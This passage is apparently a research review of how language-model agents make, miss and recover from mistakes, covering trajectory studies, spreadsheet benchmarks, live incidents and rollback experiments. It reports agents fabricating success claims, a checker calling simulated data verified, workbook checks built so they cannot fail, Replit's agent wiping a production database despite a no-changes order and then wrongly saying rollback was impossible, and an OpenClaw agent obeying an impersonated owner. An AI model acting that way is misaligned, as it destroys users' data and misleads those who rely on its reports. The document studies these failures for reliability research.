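Mao and colleagues argue that an agent's ordered log makes hidden state less of a problem than it is for people. Their argument is strongest for half-executed cells. When a cell raises the price and then crashes, the error message normally shows which line failed. An agent that knows its environment keeps the effects of earlier lines can conclude that the price has already gone up, and rerun only the rest. A person could do the same, but many look only at the broken line.

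But the log protects the agent only if the agent uses it correctly, still has it, and is the only one changing the state. The experiments give some reason to doubt each condition.

An agent may have the relevant information and not use it. The trained copy of Qwen3-8B had its earlier steps in the context, along with a list of the variables that still existed, but it kept asking for variables that weren't on the list. In LongDS, Xu and colleagues checked that every answer could be worked out from the requests and the data, but the agents still lost track. Neither result directly refutes Mao and colleagues, because the small model had learned habits that didn't suit its kernel and LongDS doesn't isolate hidden state. But both suggest that an agent can have a record of what happened and still not know the current state, especially when it has to piece that state together from dozens of steps.

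Lost context is a more direct problem. In LACUNA, the models answered perfectly when they had the needed value and almost always failed when they didn't. A log that the harness has shortened therefore protects the agent only if it keeps the parts the agent needs. A log may also have gaps from the start, even if it records everything the agent saw in the right order. Mehrotra and colleagues describe an agent that viewed a file through a tool that left out a line the correct repair would have changed. The agent edited the file anyway, and the next test failed.

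The agent can fill some of these gaps by reading the kernel, but the kernel shows only which values are stored, not whether they are correct, so the agent may still need the log.

In a shared session, the agent's log covers only its own actions, so a colleague may rerun a cell, or another program may change a file, without leaving a trace in the agent's context. In the tests of stale observations by Liu and colleagues, the history was also intact, and the agents went wrong because they relied on it.

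When one agent hands work to another, the receiver usually gets a report instead of the full log. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) studied this kind of hand-over with eight models in more than 12,000 runs. A senior agent had to reach a decision or write a summary based on material from subordinates. The settings imitated peer review, appeal courts and parliamentary inquiries, which have rules for how the senior person must treat that material.

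The senior agents adopted a planted procedural error in only 2.9% of their rulings, so they didn't simply copy what they received. They were much worse at passing on doubts, and some models left out the limitations that witnesses had stated in up to 65% of the witness claims they cited. In other tests, the senior agents followed a majority of generic reviews in up to 71% of decisions.

Su tested written reports, not notebooks or spreadsheets, but leaving out a limitation could do the same damage in those. Suppose one agent reports a total of 1,210 and adds that it isn't sure whether the price increase ran once or twice. If a summary omits that warning, the next agent receives only the number, with no sign that it may be wrong. In Su's experiment, reminding the senior agents of their duties reduced these failures but did not eliminate them, and it also changed how the agents behaved in the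 control conditions.

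## Records of failed agent runs and of damage to live systems

Researchers who plant a mistake know where it is, but when an agent fails on its own, someone has to find the mistake in the *trajectory*, the full record of the agent's actions and observations in one run. They usually work backwards from the failure, checking the result it depended on, then the result before that, until they reach a step that went wrong even though everything it relied on was correct. That step is the *root cause*, the earliest uncorrected mistake that leads to the failure. The *error horizon* is the number of steps from the root cause to the first visible sign of the mistake.

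The missing repository traces back to the agent's choice to rename its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the directory for Turner. The agent then sent a message to the wrong colleague, falsely believed it had asked Turner, and waited for 81 turns.

Wang and colleagues identify the decision to rename the account as the root cause. The agent did not react to evidence of the problem in two later observations. Another reader might blame the message instead, since sending it to the right person would probably have saved the run whatever the account was called. Researchers therefore distinguish between the earliest mistake that led to the failure and the *decisive* mistake, whose correction would have prevented it. These are often, but not always, the same step.

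### Where 95 failed runs went wrong

Wang and colleagues applied this method to 95 other failed runs. In 88 of them, a team of agents had to answer a question with tools such as web search and code. The other seven came from a mixed collection. The language model Claude did all the reading. A fresh copy read each run from start to finish and filled in a form with 38 fields, citing a specific place in the record for every step it named.

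In the 88 question-answering runs, the root cause occurred a median of 18% of the way through. The failing answer, or the end of the run, came a median of 5.5 steps later, though in one case it took 126 steps. Across all 95 runs, 42% of the root causes were wrong decisions by agents that had adequate information, 26% were fabrications, and 11% were observations that an agent had misread or dropped. The failure came a median of 8.5 steps after a misread observation, compared with 5 steps after a fabrication.

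In 68 runs (72%), agents could have noticed the mistake before the failure because the record contained something that contradicted it. In 32 of those runs, the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs. In another 60 (88%), an agent either had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19 runs). In one of these 60 runs, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

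An agent, tool or verifier flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%), but no response in the sample fully removed the mistake, and only four partly removed it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying belief, so the problem returned in a slightly different form.

Agents in some of these runs fixed real errors before a different mistake made the run fail. The records cannot show how often agents repair their mistakes, because the sample contains only failed runs and annotators recorded the earliest mistake whose consequences reached the failure. If an agent had fully repaired a mistake, the run would probably have succeeded, or the annotator would have named a different root cause. The figures for ignored evidence have a similar weakness, because nobody counted how often agents in successful runs ignore evidence too.

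### Which controls would have reached the mistake

For each run, the annotator also listed the kinds of control that would have detected the mistake and could have acted on the affected state, then picked the most direct one.

| Control | Would have reached the mistake (of 95 runs) | Most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads evidence the agent did not use | 70 | 11 |
| Task contract: goal and limits fixed in writing at the start | 64 | 17 |
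| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 41 | 17 |
| Rule for stopping a run that is stuck | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance: a recorded source for every stored fact | 36 | 20 |
| Human review | 31 | 0 |
| Fixed rules on permitted actions | 30 | 3 |
| Tests | 20 | 8 |
| Coordination rules between agents | 18 | 4 |
| Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data | 4 | 1 |
| Checkpoint and restore | 1 | 0 |

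These are judgements about what a control would have done, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The judge comes first partly because the table describes it as reading exactly the evidence everyone else ignored, which 72% of the runs contain. A real judge may ignore that evidence too. Provenance has a narrower but more concrete use, since a rule against storing any claim without a source would have rejected most of the fabrications.

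Wang and colleagues also estimate that restoring the agent's own state to just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. The last row differs from this estimate probably because a saved copy cannot detect a mistake, so something else has to trigger the restore. Restoring to that point would not have been enough in 56 runs, because the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and the agent would have repeated it. Only recovery experiments can test whether restored checkpoints help in practice.

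### How far to trust the annotator

No human checked the 95 records for agreement, but people had already marked the decisive step in the 88 question-answering runs, which allows a partial check. Claude, the annotator, chose the same step in 45% of these runs and came within one step in 59%. The within-one-step rate was 66% for the shorter runs, which had about nine steps, and 45% for the longer ones, which had about 33. Picking a step at random would give roughly 31% and 9%. Claude therefore did much better than chance, although some of the agreement may only reflect that both sets of marks fall early in the run.

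When Claude and the people chose different steps, Claude usually chose the earlier one (37 runs against 11). This would be expected if Claude was looking for the first mistake and the people for the decisive one. Exact steps are hard to find automatically. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work on the same collection in which the best method found the decisive step only 14.2% of the time. *TrajAudit* (2026) tries to make the search easier for coding agents' runs by using the errors from failed tests to pick out the most suspicious part of the run.

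A record can also mislead people about who made the mistake. In 26 of the 58 longer runs in the full collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. A simple text search of the raw records found the crashes, so this finding doesn't depend on Claude's reading.

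None of the 95 runs changed a shared outside system, so the study can't show how agents behave after a mistake has sent an email or altered a customer's record, where restoring a saved copy helps least.

### Early mistakes and late signs in coding runs

Coding agents leave more behind in their environment, and a much larger study covers them. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 failed. The agents used seven models and three harnesses, and all attempted the same 89 command-line tasks. Claude drafted the annotations for this study as well, but two people independently reviewed every failed run and settled the final labels.

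They marked three moments in each failed run: the decisive error; the *lock-in*, after which the agent never got back on course; and the first observable sign that something was wrong. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. Half of the failed runs had reached the decisive error by step 7, the lock-in by about step 12 and the first sign by about step 16, so the agent was typically past the point of recovery before the error was visible.

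In one run, an agent had to build a website in a code repository. At step 2, it tried to change into the repository's folder, but the command left it where it was and printed nothing. The agent took the lack of output to mean that the command had worked, and built the site in the wrong folder. The first sign of the mistake came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository and got an error because it wasn't in one. Printing the name of the current folder at step 3 would have shown that it was in the wrong place.

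Mismatches between an agent's context and the state of its environment seem to be common. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest single cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%, was acting on an unchecked assumption about the task or the environment. Another 24.0% came from missing knowledge and 14.9% from ignoring a stated requirement. They classify 57.9% of the errors as *epistemic*, meaning that the agent could have avoided them with information it already had or could easily have obtained.

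Mistakes were also common in successful runs, 71% of which contained at least one error that the agent recovered from, in a median of five steps. Error signals were about equally frequent in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one signal before recovery became impossible in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed runs.

That contrast probably exaggerates the difference in how attentive the agents were. A successful run never locks in, so the agent has the whole run to respond. In a failed run, only the steps before lock-in count, and the first sign often comes after that. Failed runs may also involve harder tasks. But the comparison includes successful runs, which the 95-run study doesn't, and it fits the idea that agents often fail even with useful evidence available.

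After lock-in, only 18% of the failed runs ended quickly. In 24%, the agent detected that something was wrong but kept repairing the wrong thing, for a median of 21 further steps. These runs accounted for 39% of the steps wasted after lock-in. Where state persists, such repairs can do further harm, because each may change something that was correct.

The two studies' findings differ on how often fabrication causes failure. It was the root cause in about a quarter of the 95 runs. Among the coding agents, 26% of failed runs contained fabricated claims of success, but 84% of the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it mostly hid a failure already under way. The difference may come from the systems studied. Fabrication was the root cause in 39% of the runs by one team of question-answering agents and in 7% of those by another. In a question-answering task an invented fact can go straight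 into the answer, whereas a coding agent's invented file still has to pass a test.

These failures are also harder to catch during a run than they look in hindsight. Zhao and colleagues used another model to detect which unfinished runs were already lost, and it was right in 82% of the cases it flagged. But even when given the task's requirements, it found only 28.8% of the lost runs, and it rarely flagged one before lock-in.

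The study covers models from 2025, and newer ones may fail less often or in other places. It also leaves out runs that crashed or never finished, which could include some of the worst loops.

### Databases, and files that agents stop rereading

Silent errors are a particular problem in data work, because a query with a missing condition still returns a table. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, a study from April 2026, gives a representative case. An agent builds an intermediate table early in an analysis and leaves out the filter `is_deleted = false`, so the table includes records the organisation has marked as deleted. Every later analysis uses that table, so all the totals are too high.

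As an invented example, suppose the table lists 1,000 customers, 80 of whom have been deleted. A report will then give 1,000 customers instead of 920, which is 8.7% too high. Revenue per customer may be too low, if the deleted customers have stopped buying. Two reports built from this table will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the error. The later queries can all be correct and still return wrong results, which makes those results cascade errors.

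The study collected more than 3,100 runs in web browsing, operating systems, databases and simulated robotics. A language model sorted the failures into seven categories. It put 72.5% of them in the four categories that arise as a run unfolds: trouble with the environment, misunderstood instructions, poor planning and accumulated earlier errors. The other 27.5% fell under false assumptions, forgotten constraints and limits of memory.

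These shares don't match well with those for coding agents, where unchecked assumptions alone caused 30.7% of the decisive errors, partly because the categories overlap. An agent that forgets a constraint, assumes something in its place and builds on the result belongs in three of them. The percentages therefore depend a good deal on who classifies the errors. In a test on 40 runs, the model agreed well with one human annotator (0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but two human annotators agreed less well with each other (0.61).

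Mehrotra and colleagues avoided such labels by measuring what agents looked at. Their tool VESTIGE replays a run and builds a graph that connects each action to the files it read or changed and, where possible, to the files that the known solution involves. In each of 36 artificial cases with known dependencies, it kept every required file and excluded an irrelevant one.

The researchers applied VESTIGE to 72,562 runs by software agents, but only 4,987 of those runs were used for the earlier finding that rereading of the files that matter declines more steeply in failed runs. The extra decline is about 5% per doubling of the distance (95% confidence interval 0.8% to 8.9%).

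That is a small effect per doubling, but distances in a long run vary widely. If the same ratio held over ten doublings, from about 100 tokens to about 100,000, the relative rate would fall by roughly 40%. The interval for that drop would be 8% to 61%, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain. A missing reread also isn't always a mistake, since the agent may still remember the file. VESTIGE measures whether the agent reread the file, which is easier to establish than whether it needed to.

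### Why agents' spreadsheets come out wrong

For spreadsheets, the best evidence on what causes agents' errors comes from finished workbooks, not from step-by-step records. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 agents on MBABench-2.0, a benchmark of 101 tasks that involve building financial workbooks from scratch. Each task had questions with known answers. On tasks of medium difficulty or harder, the most accurate agent got every answer right only 59% of the time. The researchers then looked for the cause of the error in each workbook that had a wrong answer.

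| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misread instructions | 44% | Paying the full monthly salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Repaying debt only from cash while an agreed credit line stood unused |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Building error | 11% | Modelling 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| Missing sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

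The 12 agents built on Claude and GPT models had wrong answers on fewer tasks than the other eight agents. Misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85% of their faulty workbooks. Building errors and delivery failures together accounted for 13%, compared with 47% for the other eight. Poeltl and colleagues conclude that the stronger agents are much better at building a workbook but no better at avoiding misreadings and poor judgement.

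An inspector who checks an agent's spreadsheet by reading the formulas looks for wrong references, broken patterns and typed-in numbers. But if the agent has misunderstood how often the company pays its staff, every formula may correctly implement the wrong instruction. To find that mistake, the inspector has to check the spreadsheet against the request, much as a field auditor needs the developer's help to discover that something is missing.

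Different agents can also make the same misreading. One task asked for the cash movement in a company's share capital, which was 26.4 million. Seven agents gave the balance instead, 933.6 million. Anyone who treated their agreement as confirmation would have accepted a figure about 35 times the correct one.

Such a mistake then spreads like any other. That task requires a model of a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, and if a $100 expense is left out of the cash account on one day, the cash balance is wrong on every day after it. A mistake can also leave the answer unchanged. In the earlier *MBABench*, an agent added up the wrong range of quarters and still got the expected figure because the quarterly values were so close. The workbook would have passed a comparison of answers, but it would have given a wrong result as soon as the figures changed.

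Many agents build checks into their workbooks, but some of these checks can't fail. One agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does. Another built a master indicator that shows "OK" unless a check returns "FAIL", so it still shows "OK" when a check breaks and returns an error value. Poeltl and colleagues found master indicators that could hide broken checks in dozens of workbooks by several agents. Such an "OK" is probably worse than no check at all for the next person or agent who opens the file.

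These causes explain the result but not how the run reached it. A finished workbook doesn't show when the agent misread the request, or whether it later saw something that should have led it to correct the mistake.

### Incidents in live systems

The runs described so far took place in test environments, where a reset removes the damage. When an agent works on a live system, the evidence is usually the user's account, sometimes with screenshots, and seldom a full trajectory. A few cases are clear enough to trace the system's state, what the agent apparently believed, and what it did.

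In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The production database, which held records on more than 1,000 executives and companies, was intact. According to the agent's later explanation, it saw queries come back empty, concluded that something was wrong with the database, and ran a command that wiped the data.

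The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. He tried one anyway, and it worked. This was the agent's second mistake about the environment, and it could have made the loss permanent if Lemkin had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced a separation between development and production databases, which would have kept the command away from the live data. The first part of the chain of events is less certain than the second because it relies on an explanation that the language model wrote afterwards, which is not a log and may be only a plausible story.

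In the same month, a user of Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works in the command line, asked it to move the contents of one folder into a new one. According to the user's reconstruction, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent treated it as successful and began moving the files. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist renames the file to the folder's name, so each file overwrote the one before it and only the last survived. The agent made the same false assumption as the one that built its website in the wrong folder. Checking the directory before the first move would have prevented the loss.

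*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* retells several incidents that Shapira and colleagues documented in 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent system that handles email. In one, agents kept saving large attachments and adding to their own memory files, without tracking how much they had stored, until the mail server was too full to serve its users. Each save was reasonable by itself, so a reader who works backwards through the record may not find a single wrong step that caused the failure.

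In another OpenClaw case, someone got two agents to relay messages to each other. Neither had a rule for stopping, and they left background processes running. In a third case, an attacker posed as the agent's owner in a new channel. The agent accepted the claimed identity and carried out privileged commands without checking. This resembles the account renamed "Alex Turner", except that here a person supplied the false name on purpose.

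### What incidents cannot show about frequency

These cases are not enough to estimate how often agents damage live systems, because nobody has published the number of sessions in which agents in these products could have done such damage. The same few incidents would be consistent with one serious loss in 10,000 sessions or one in 10 million.

Published incidents probably also overrepresent sudden, visible destruction and underrepresent quiet errors, as the archive of spreadsheet horror stories does. A deleted database is obvious within minutes and makes a good story, but people may never notice a customer total that is 8.7% too high. A user who restores a backup in time has little reason to write about it. In some of the OpenClaw cases, people were actively trying to make the agents fail, so even a complete count of failures would depend on how persistent those people were as well as on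 the agents' weaknesses.

The trajectory studies have a known number of runs, but they don't show how often agents make harmful changes in ordinary use either. The coding agents completed between 19% and 45% of their tasks, depending on the model and the harness, on a benchmark designed to be hard. To estimate that rate, a provider would have to log every session in which an agent could change live data and count the harmful changes, including those that someone reversed before they did any damage.

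## Recovery experiments: noticing, repairing and rolling back

Recovery experiments put an agent into a state that already contains a known mistake and measure what it does next. Records of past runs show which mistakes agents repaired, but not how a run would have gone if the agent had acted differently.

Recovery experiments measure three separate abilities. Suppose an agent has raised the price twice in the three-cell notebook, so the kernel holds 121 instead of 110, and a report already gives the total as 1,210. *Noticing* means recognising that the earlier work contains an error. *Repairing* means correcting the price, the total and the report. *Rolling back* means restoring the kernel and files to their state before the second increase and continuing from there. An agent can have one of these abilities without the others. It may correct the price but forget the report, or restart the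 whole task without learning what went wrong.

### Taking over from a hidden mistake

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well computer-use agents notice and repair mistakes. These agents operate desktop programs through screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard, and often a command line. The tasks take place on an office manager's simulated computer, with 17 applications for email, banking, shopping and other uses. The researchers joined short tasks into longer ones by making the result of one an input to the next, so the agent has to find a value that the original short task's instruction gave it. A program then carried out each combined task on a fresh copy of the computer and recorded the correct value at every step.

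Six agents attempted the tasks. The researchers compared the failed runs with the recorded values to find each root cause, and people checked the results for the test set of 619 failed runs on 100 tasks. Experts also corrected any unrelated earlier mistakes so that each run contained only one mistake. The researchers then replayed the recorded actions to rebuild the state of the computer 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 steps after the root cause. They excluded points after the mistake had become obvious or the run had ended, which left 2,250 corrupted states.

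Each agent resumed from states in its own failed runs. It received the task and the earlier steps as its own history, with no warning that anything was wrong, and could take up to 100 more steps.

The agents made these mistakes themselves. Faulty planning and misread information caused 57% of the failures, while wrong clicks and typing errors caused 19%. The median error horizon was 17 steps. In one run, an agent called Kimi-K3 had to repeat the user's usual order from a restaurant. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The mistake became visible only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

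The table shows the results for four of the agents. In each cell, the first figure is how often the agent noticed a problem in the earlier work, and the second is how often it completed the task in at least one of three tries.

| Agent (corrupted states) | 0 steps after the mistake | 5 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps | 20 steps | 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 (69) | 20.1% / 20.1% | 26.7% / 24.3% | 32.3% / 20.9% | 28.6% / 20.1% | 16.2% / 25.5% | 21.0% / 18.9% |
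| Claude Opus 4.8 (139) | 18.9% / 0.0% | 44.0% / 0.0% | 39.1% / 4.5% | 22.7% / 5.3% | 18.8% / 7.7% | 27.3% / 0.0% |
| Kimi-K3 (175) | 13.9% / 11.6% | 7.8% / 8.6% | 10.0% / 7.4% | 11.1% / 11.8% | 18.5% / 23.1% | 15.0% / 9.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B (613) | 24.7% / 6.4% | 28.3% / 6.1% | 30.3% / 4.4% | 30.4% / 3.7% | 32.7% / 4.6% | 21.8% / 2.3% |

The other two agents, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and OpenCUA-72B, noticed a problem 14% to 26% of the time and completed at most 1.2% of the tasks.

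Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of noticing its mistakes of any agent at any depth, 44.0% at five steps after the mistake, but it completed none of the tasks from that point. GPT 5.5 had the highest completion rate, 25.5% at 20 steps after the mistake, although it noticed a problem only 16.2% of the time at that depth. A task counts as failed if even one requirement is unmet, and GPT 5.5 still earned 55% to 69% of the available partial credit.

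Agents that do well from a clean start don't necessarily notice more of their own mistakes. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of the original short tasks but noticed at most 18.5% of its mistakes, while OpenCUA-72B completed only 5.1% and noticed up to 26.1%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kimi-K3 because each agent faced only its own failures. A stronger agent has probably already avoided the obvious mistakes, so those that remain may be harder to spot.

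### Why noticing a mistake helps so little

Hu and colleagues also sorted individual runs by whether the agent had noticed the mistake. Averaged across the six agents, the success rate was 15.6% in runs where the agent noticed it and 12.2% in runs where it didn't. Every agent succeeded more often when it noticed the mistake, but the average difference was small. Agents often pointed out a problem but then left the affected data unchanged or corrected only some of the consequences.

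A run can succeed even when the agent isn't recorded as noticing the mistake, partly because of how the study measured noticing. A language model read only the first three pieces of reasoning after the takeover, so it missed agents that noticed later or fixed something without comment. An agent can also fix some mistakes without diagnosing them. In nearly a quarter of the failed runs, the root cause was stopping too early or running out of steps, which an agent can fix by continuing to work.

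The 15.6% and 12.2% aren't comparable with the completion rates in the table, because they come from a program that checks the final state, whereas a language model judged completion against every requirement. The program is evidently more lenient. The language model judged only about 7% of the tasks complete in at least one of three tries, averaged over all agents and depths, and the rate for a single try can't be higher under the same test. The program also missed a third of the wrong values inserted to test its checks in one round of task construction, although the researchers then dropped tasks whose checks caught fewer than half.

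As more steps pass after a mistake, agents sometimes notice it more often but complete the task less often. Between 20 and 25 steps after the mistake, GPT 5.5's awareness rose from 16.2% to 21.0%, while its completion rate fell from 25.5% to 18.9%. Claude Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern. Hu and colleagues suggest that a mistake is easier to notice once it has affected more of the work. But the agents could see only the latest 20 screenshots, so after 25 steps they could no longer see where the mistake began. They had to work out the cause from its effects, and they had more to correct.

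This explanation is plausible, but those two agents are weak evidence for it. GPT 5.5 had only 69 states in total, or about a dozen per depth, so one or two tasks could account for the change. Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B noticed less often over the same interval. The failures also differ between depths, because the later depths include only mistakes that stayed hidden for a long time. EvoCUA-32B is a better example, with 613 states. Its awareness rose from 24.7% right after the mistake to 30.4% at 15 steps, while completion fell from 6.4% to 3.7%. The original screenshot was still in view at 15 steps, so the growing number of consequences is a more likely cause of the fall in completion than lost context.

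### Training on recoveries

Most training data for computer-use agents shows successful runs, or mistakes that someone corrects at once. Hu and colleagues built 8,577 examples in which the correction comes later. They gave the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B a run containing a mistake and a hint about which step was wrong. If the model failed, they added to the hint the evidence that contradicted the step, and then the affected data. They kept the first continuation that passed the final check and removed the hint from the example, so the trained model would learn to find the mistake without one.

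They also trained a second copy on the same amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks, to separate the effect of learning to recover from the effect of extra practice. The table compares both copies with the untrained model. The first three columns are averages over the six depths and use states from the untrained model's own failures.

| Training | Noticed the mistake | Partial credit | Completed in any of three tries | Short tasks completed from a clean start |
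|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

Training on recoveries made the model notice far more mistakes and do more of the remaining work, but it still almost never finished a task, and it finished none when 20 or more steps had passed since the mistake. The model improved more on tasks it started from scratch. That improvement is perhaps more useful, since agents make their own mistakes during those tasks too. On a separate benchmark of live websites, completion rose from 24.1% to 34.9%.

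Some of the gain may come from imitating another model rather than learning to recover, because another model supplied the continuation when the base model failed even with every hint.

The trained model also outperformed other agents on tasks those agents had failed. Immediately after the mistake, it completed 16.6% of Kimi-K3's tasks, while Kimi-K3 itself completed 11.6%. But 20 steps after the mistake, Kimi-K3 did better, completing 23.1% compared with the trained model's 15.2%.

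### When a recovery step does harm

Runs in which the agent noticed a mistake may have contained easier mistakes than the other runs, so the gap between 15.6% and 12.2% doesn't show how much noticing helped. To measure the effect of a recovery step, researchers need to know what would have happened without it.

In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-14B carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game. A quarter of the way through, the harness replaced what the agent saw with what it had seen two actions earlier. The game itself didn't change. After a set number of further actions, the researchers split the run into two copies with identical histories. In one, the agent looked around again and received an up-to-date description, which they call a *refresh*. In the other, it carried on without one.

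A *rescue* is a task that succeeds only with the refresh, and a *harm* is one that succeeds only without it. Among 106 tasks, an immediate refresh after an outdated observation rescued 17 and harmed 10, a net gain of seven tasks, or 6.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −3 to 16). When nothing was wrong with the observation, a refresh rescued two tasks and harmed six. An average success rate would not show most of these changes, because the rescues and harms largely cancel out.

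The researchers also tried *replanning*, in which the agent reconsiders its next actions using only what is already in its context. In a separate set of 67 tasks, a refresh four actions after the outdated observation raised success by 13.4 points, while replanning raised it by 1.5. Replanning may have helped less because the agent still believed the outdated description. When the observation was correct, an immediate refresh lowered success by 9.0 points and replanning lowered it by 14.9.

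But new information doesn't explain all of the benefit. In a third version, the harness made the same request to the game but hid the answer from the model. This still rescued eight of the ten tasks that a full refresh had rescued. Perhaps any interruption can get a small model to abandon a failing course of action, but the experiment doesn't establish why the hidden request helped.

Since a refresh can do harm, Xiao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to decide when to use one. It estimates three things from the run so far: the chance that the agent has received a bad observation, the chance of success if it carries on, and the chance of success after a refresh. Across 75 new tasks, each run under four conditions, the model raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming two. It never triggered a refresh when the observation was correct. A simpler rule, which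 refreshed whenever something looked wrong, raised success by 1.7 to 2 percentage points, depending on how often it acted. The study was too small to show which approach was better.

A refresh corrects only what the agent believes, so it would not repair the price of 121 in the notebook.

### Getting back to an earlier state

An agent that can't work out everything a mistake has affected might do better to return to the state before the mistake. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether computer-use agents can do this with the mouse and keyboard, without a saved copy to restore.

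They started from successful runs and kept those that succeeded again in three exact replays. They picked a point in each run as the target and had the agent deliberately do something wrong there, usually in a single step. The agent then had a few steps to get back to the target.

Bang and colleagues compared screenshots to check whether the agent had recovered, but a screenshot may not show a changed setting or file. They therefore also replayed the rest of the original run from the state the agent had reached. If the same actions still completed the task, the hidden parts of the state were presumably right too.

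Without any instruction to go back, Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned to the target in 27% of cases when it had up to two steps, and in 6% when it had up to ten. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.4 were 18% and 5%, and EvoCUA-32B's rate was at most 2%. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely restore an earlier state on their own initiative. However, these figures may understate how often agents repair their mistakes. An agent that undoes the wrong step and then continues the task is no longer in the target state, so replaying the old actions may fail even though the repair worked. This would also explain why success rates fell when agents had more steps.

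When the researchers told the agents to return and showed them the target, success rose by about 18 percentage points on average. The gains were much larger for general-purpose models than for open models trained specifically to operate computers. Bang and colleagues suspect that training only on runs that move forward weakens a model's ability to go back. This is consistent with Hu and colleagues' finding that training on recoveries helps.

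Returning to an earlier state helps an agent if the rollback works. For 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, the researchers rebuilt earlier states exactly and let the agent continue from them. The agent did better when it resumed partway through a task than when it started over, especially when it had only a few tries.

When the agents had to return to an earlier state by themselves during ordinary tasks, success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for the small model Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B. Each figure is the average of two runs, and results varied between runs by about as much as these changes. The likely danger is that an agent returns only partway. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu after the return, and the agent carried on as if the menu were still open.

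### Restoring the files and the context together

A harness can restore state more reliably than the agent can. Wang and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of 95 failed runs, but nobody reran them to check. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a harness extension that lets agents try restoring their own state.

It works in five steps:

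1. Each time the model produces an output, the extension saves a checkpoint, which consists of the agent's context and the state of the files in its workspace at that moment.
2. When the agent decides that it is stuck, it asks for a list of earlier checkpoints. Each entry summarises what the agent did there and which files changed.
3. The agent picks one and writes a note to its earlier self about what it tried, what failed and what to do differently.
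4. The extension puts the files back, which includes restoring deleted ones and removing new ones. It also cuts the context back to the same point, using the log instead of running the earlier actions again.
5. It adds the note, along with any from earlier attempts, to the restored context, and the agent continues.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 software engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements that affect one another. In one task, an agent has to remove leaked passwords from a code repository and rescue developers' unfinished work, which survives there only as fragments that no branch refers to. Removing the passwords thoroughly also deletes those fragments, so the agent has to rescue the work first.

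The experiment compared AgentRewind with three alternatives: letting the agent continue from where it was, restarting it in a fresh workspace with notes on its earlier failures, and letting it continue while a small safety model checked every action and blocked those it classified as unsafe. The table shows the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Strategy | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
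|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Restart with notes | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue with safety review | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

One task shows where the advantage comes from. The agent had to repair a software library for astronomical images and then make a catalogue of image files, six of which were deliberately broken and had to stay unchanged. An agent that continued ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the broken files with valid ones. It later made new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted got the originals back every time but lost its repairs to the library, and failed in 26 attempts. The agent with AgentRewind made the same mistake, but went back to just before it ran the program, which restored the files and kept the repairs. It then ran the program with the right setting.

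The poor result for safety review is weak evidence about reviewing in general, because the reviewer was a model with about 4 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and it could only block actions, not repair anything.

In a stricter comparison, Zhuang and colleagues started from 50 runs in which the agent had continued without going back and failed. They made two copies of each final state, gave one to each of two agents, and told both that the run had failed repeatedly. Only one agent could return to an earlier state. It completed 15 of the 50 tasks, and the other completed four.

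Restoring only part of the state can be worse than restoring nothing. GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time when its context and files were both restored and the note was included, compared with 62.2% when it continued without restoring anything. Restoring the context but not the files lowered success to 43.9%, and left the agent with no record of changes that were still in its files. Restoring the files but not the context gave 65.9%. Restoring both but leaving out the note gave 51.2%, probably because the agent often repeated the mistake.

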